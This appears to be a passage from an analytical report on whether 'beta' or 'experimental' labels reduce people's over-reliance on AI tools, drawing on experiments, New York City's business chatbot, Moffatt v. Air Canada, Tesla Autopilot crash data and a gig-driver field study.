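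Knowing an AI's error rate therefore doesn't ensure that people will resist its errors, though here it should have been enough. People without the AI judged these samples correctly about 96% of the time. Someone that accurate should follow a recommendation that contradicts her own reading only if she thinks the AI is right more than 96% of the time, and hardly anyone who estimated its error rate at around 20% could have believed that.

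Several explanations are possible. People may have read the recommendation without looking carefully at the picture, because both appeared at once. They may have looked, seen a majority of one colour and doubted what they saw. Or they may have worked out the error rate only towards the end, after following many of the mistakes. A notice would have to prompt people to look in the first case, give them confidence in what they see in the second, and reach them early in the third. Researchers could test the first explanation by showing the picture and asking for an answer before the recommendation appears, as Kovach and colleagues did with their photographs.

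People also differed widely around the group averages. Among people given no figure in the first experiment, the share of the AI's mistakes that each person followed had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. It would have been about 14 if everyone had been equally likely to follow each mistake, so some people must have followed most of the mistakes while many others followed few or none. A notice may lower the average by changing the behaviour of a small number of people who follow most mistakes, and a developer would want to know whether it changes what they do.

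In the third experiment, people who followed more of the AI's mistakes also tended to think it was more accurate. The correlation was 0.374, so beliefs about accuracy account for about 14% of the variation in how many mistakes people followed. Some of this link probably reflects the reverse effect, because a person who accepts a wrong recommendation doesn't count it as an error. A status label directly does no more than lower people's opinion of a tool, so it may have only a modest effect on how often they follow the tool's mistakes.

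People seem to give an AI moderate influence both when it deserves more, as in the fact-checking experiment, and when it deserves less, as with the tissue samples. To help in both situations, a notice would have to make people compare the AI's accuracy on the case at hand with their own.

Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it carried an explicit warning about bias, and that the warning could outweigh the model's demonstrated performance. An "experimental" label left on screen might similarly lead a doctor to doubt a program's flags even after months of confirmed diagnoses have given her good reason to trust them.

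## What happened with labelled products in use

New York City's chatbot for business owners and Tesla's driver-assistance software have both been labelled "beta" while in public use. Both are closer to an "experimental" label than most of the experiments so far, and people used them for real decisions. However, nobody compared users who saw the label with similar users who didn't. Cases like these can show that a label failed to prevent a particular error, but not how many errors it prevented, because someone who reads a notice, checks an answer and rejects it rarely leaves a record, whereas failures attract journalists and investigators.

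### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its chatbot in October 2023. According to Government Technology, the chatbot's page had three columns, which listed sample questions, capabilities and limitations. The capabilities column said the bot was "trained to provide you official NYC business information", while the limitations column said it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city also warned users to verify the answers. But according to the city's *Transcript* of the launch, officials had promoted the bot as an alternative to scanning "Web page after Web page", and anyone who verified every answer would still have had to do much of that reading.

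In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's business chatbot was giving illegal advice. According to its answers, businesses could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A city spokesperson responded that the bot was a "clearly marked pilot beta product", according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*.

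The city then made the label more prominent, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). The page now called the bot "a beta product" that might give "inaccurate or incomplete" answers. Users were asked to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. This notice was better because it directed people to contrary evidence. But when The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the bot answered yes. A user who asked the same question would have seen that reassurance after the notice, closer to the moment of decision.

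The bot also kept making mistakes. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported answers that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites and that businesses did not have to compost. Users would doubt the cheese answer even without a label. But the composting answer is plausible, and an owner who doesn't know the rule has no contrary evidence to weigh unless she checks the city's web pages.

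"Occasionally" is a claim about how often New York City's small business chatbot makes errors. But when a council member asked in 2024 whether the chatbot had become accurate, the city official who replied had no error figures. He said that upgrades had reduced the errors and that the city was open about the chatbot's limitations (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

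According to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024), more than 141,000 people had visited the business site and more than 19,000 had asked the chatbot questions. In citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), Matthew Fraser, the city's technology chief, says his office reviewed every occasion on which someone asked one of the questions in the news reports, and found very few cases beyond the reported ones. The review was more systematic than a collection of anecdotes, but it covered only mistakes that had already become public. A log of answers also doesn't record what users did next.

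New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists just 16 questions or complaints about the whole business site that year. The bot could still have done considerable harm, since someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it.

The same report lists adjustments to the bot in April 2024 and new language models in May and June, soon after the notice changed. Even with complete records, a comparison of what users did before and after would therefore mix the effect of the notice with the effect of a better tool. The city could have separated the two effects by showing the stronger notice to a random half of users and counting how many in each group opened the links. With 19,000 users, this test could have detected a difference of about two percentage points.

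By January 2026, visitors had to accept the limitations of New York City's chatbot before using it. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a message that its "beta test has ended". The label had been in place for more than two years.

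### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Shortly before the reports about New York's bot, the city's commissioner for small business services mentioned a legal case about an Air Canada chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup.

The case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to contrary evidence, a page with the airline's rule that it did not accept applications after travel.

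Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused. In a small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that the correct information was on another page of its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

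Moffatt also phoned the airline to ask about the size of the discount. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could apply for it after travelling. People can sensibly consult a second source and still miss an error because they ask about something else.

The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, so the case isn't evidence that labels fail. It shows that a link to contrary evidence may do little when users have no reason to suspect a conflict. A label could have given Moffatt a reason, particularly if it said which source was authoritative, such as "This chatbot is experimental. The linked page has the official rules." That would have answered the tribunal's question about which page to trust, though Moffatt might still not have clicked the link.

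### Tesla's "beta" and "supervised" labels

Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The contrary evidence in this case is what the driver sees on the road ahead. By 2016, drivers had to acknowledge that Autopilot was "new technology and still in a public beta phase" before they could enable it, according to a Tesla statement in Traffic Technology Today. Consumer Reports says the notice appeared on the car's large central screen.

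In a blog post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot to remain in beta until it is ten times safer*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the beta label was meant "to decrease complacency" and to indicate that the system would continue to improve. Companies rarely say so plainly that a status label is meant to make people more careful. But the two aims may conflict, since people in Reich and colleagues' experiments were more willing to use an algorithm when they knew it had improved.

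The word "beta" also meant different things to different people. Germany's vehicle regulator said it would not have approved Autopilot if the system were still in a beta phase. Musk responded on Twitter that Tesla used "beta" for any system with less than a billion miles of real-world driving, a definition a driver could hardly have guessed from the notice.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these crashes. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before the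 crash or not at all.

These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time, so they can't show how often drivers ignored the road, with or without a label. The count of crashes is also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police report.

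NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers attentive enough, but it did not assess the beta notice separately. The crashes suggest that such a notice can help an inattentive driver only if it gets her to watch the road, because she can't weigh contrary evidence she hasn't seen.

The product's name may also have counteracted the notice. NHTSA argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much, whereas other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". New York's bot had a similar problem because its warning appeared next to a promise of official information.

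A fatal crash in March 2018 suggests that even knowing about a specific fault may not stop a driver from relying on a system. In a statement published by Fortune (2018), Tesla said that the driver, named Huang, had told his family that Autopilot was unreliable at that exact location, yet he used it there anyway. If this is true, he had much stronger evidence of the fault than a "beta" label provides. But Tesla was defending its product, and we can't tell from one crash how many other drivers learned of a weak spot and took over in time.

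Tesla also used "beta" in the name of a more ambitious system, "Full Self-Driving Beta". NHTSA's review included 75 crashes with this system, one of them fatal, but did not give the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. InsideEVs reports that Tesla later renamed the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". "Supervised" is more useful to drivers than "beta" because it describes what they have to do rather than the state of the software. However, it is not a status label, and the rest of the name still suggests that the car drives itself.

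Tesla's current material combines caution with reassurance. One page includes the instruction "Do not become complacent", while another, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, claims seven times fewer major and minor collisions with the system engaged. That figure is for the system and a supervising driver together, so it doesn't show how often the system would have crashed alone, which a driver needs to know when deciding how closely to watch it.

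The crash records don't show whether the new name made a difference either, because NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) treats the "Beta" and "Supervised" versions as one product. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare that impair the system's cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the collision. An alert when glare occurs would be more useful than any permanent label, but a system can give one only if it detects the problem. NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion, and in March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation.

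### A field experiment with gig drivers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly assigning different notices to people doing their normal work. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) did something close to this with 51 American drivers for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. A tool recommended hours to work and estimated what each driver would earn, based on other drivers' past earnings. The drivers used it for up to seven days and were paid in full for taking part whether or not they followed its advice.

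Each driver saw one of four versions. The basic version gave a single estimate for the week, and another gave an estimate for each day. A third added a range from pessimistic to optimistic. The last combined the range with more cautious wording, changing "it is estimated that you will earn" to "on average, based on historical data, a driver following this schedule will earn". The table shows average trust before use, on a scale of 1 to 5, and estimates of daily trust and reliance from the researchers' statistical models.

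| Version | Trust before use | Daily trust | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Range | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Range with cautious wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Showing a range made people trust the tool more at first, even though it revealed how uncertain the estimates were. Adding the cautious wording cancelled that gain, and daily trust was also significantly lower than with the range alone.

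Chen and colleagues conclude that cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when trust was low. That would count against using a label to reduce reliance, but the evidence for it is weak. The significant difference is between the cautious version and the basic one, which lacked both the cautious wording and the range. The fair comparison is with the version that had the range alone. Reliance was 0.59 with the cautious wording and 0.50 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.486).

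The reliance score is also a poor measure of whether drivers followed advice. Drivers scored 1 for a day if they planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and completed the next day's survey, and 0 otherwise. A driver who quit the study because the surveys were tedious would therefore count as no longer relying on the tool. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days.

The drivers had contrary evidence because they learned each day what they had actually earned. They were more likely to keep using the tool when their earnings were at least as high as its estimate. The researchers call this perceived accuracy, but the measure would also count the tool as accurate when a driver earned far more than it had estimated, so drivers may have responded to good news as much as to accuracy. In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they paid more attention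 to the optimistic figure than to the average, at least to some extent, so a notice of uncertainty can leave people free to choose the number they prefer.

The experiment did not test a status label, and the researchers chose not to emphasise that the tool used AI. It had about 13 people per version, far too few to settle how wording affects behaviour. But its design is a good model for testing the label "experimental", provided that whoever runs the test records whether people follow particular recommendations.

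### Who is responsible for checking

Developers can defend a notice as a fair way to divide responsibility. No AI tool is free of errors, and some faults appear only once the public uses it. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, made this argument when he said that anyone who understands technology "knows this is how it's done". On this view, people who see the notice can decide whether to take part in the trial, and whoever is able to check the tool's outputs is responsible for doing so.

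Courts have accepted a version of this argument for professionals. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for submitting documents with citations that an AI had invented. The courts treated these submissions as failures to verify and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Lawyers have the training and the means to look up a case, and checking sources is part of their job.

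The tribunal in Moffatt's case took a different view of an ordinary customer. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that reasonable reliance on it had caused a loss. A clear warning might affect whether reliance was reasonable. Blanchard and colleagues cite the decision as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection, but it is weak evidence for this because the tribunal had no warning to consider. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it, but did not provide them. The tribunal did not decide whether a company could avoid liability with a prominent "experimental" label.

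The opposing view is that an organisation can use a notice as a substitute for fixing the tool. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that the city was "rolling out software that is unproven without oversight", according to Offenhartz. General warnings are among the easiest measures to adopt, but Blanchard and colleagues found that they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. A New York official who could not give the bot's error rate could still cite its stated limitations.

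Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* uses a chatbot with the disclaimer "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" as an example of the guideline to make clear how well a system can do what it does. Users can't tell from this disclaimer how well the system performs, which suggests that a notice may need to contain little to satisfy the guideline. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that developers should test them with their users.

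New York replaced the bot's language model twice as well as adding a notice. The objection is stronger as a point about users' effort. Correcting the bot's answer about tips protects every later user, whereas with only a notice, each of them has to find the error separately. Relying on a notice is easier to justify when the developer can't predict the errors and users can check the output quickly. Neither condition holds for a known error about a city's own rules.

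Under product safety law, regulators can judge a warning by its results. In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot and acknowledged that the system's controls might not be sufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and called the resulting misuse foreseeable. It found a defect in the car's design even though drivers had a duty to supervise the car.
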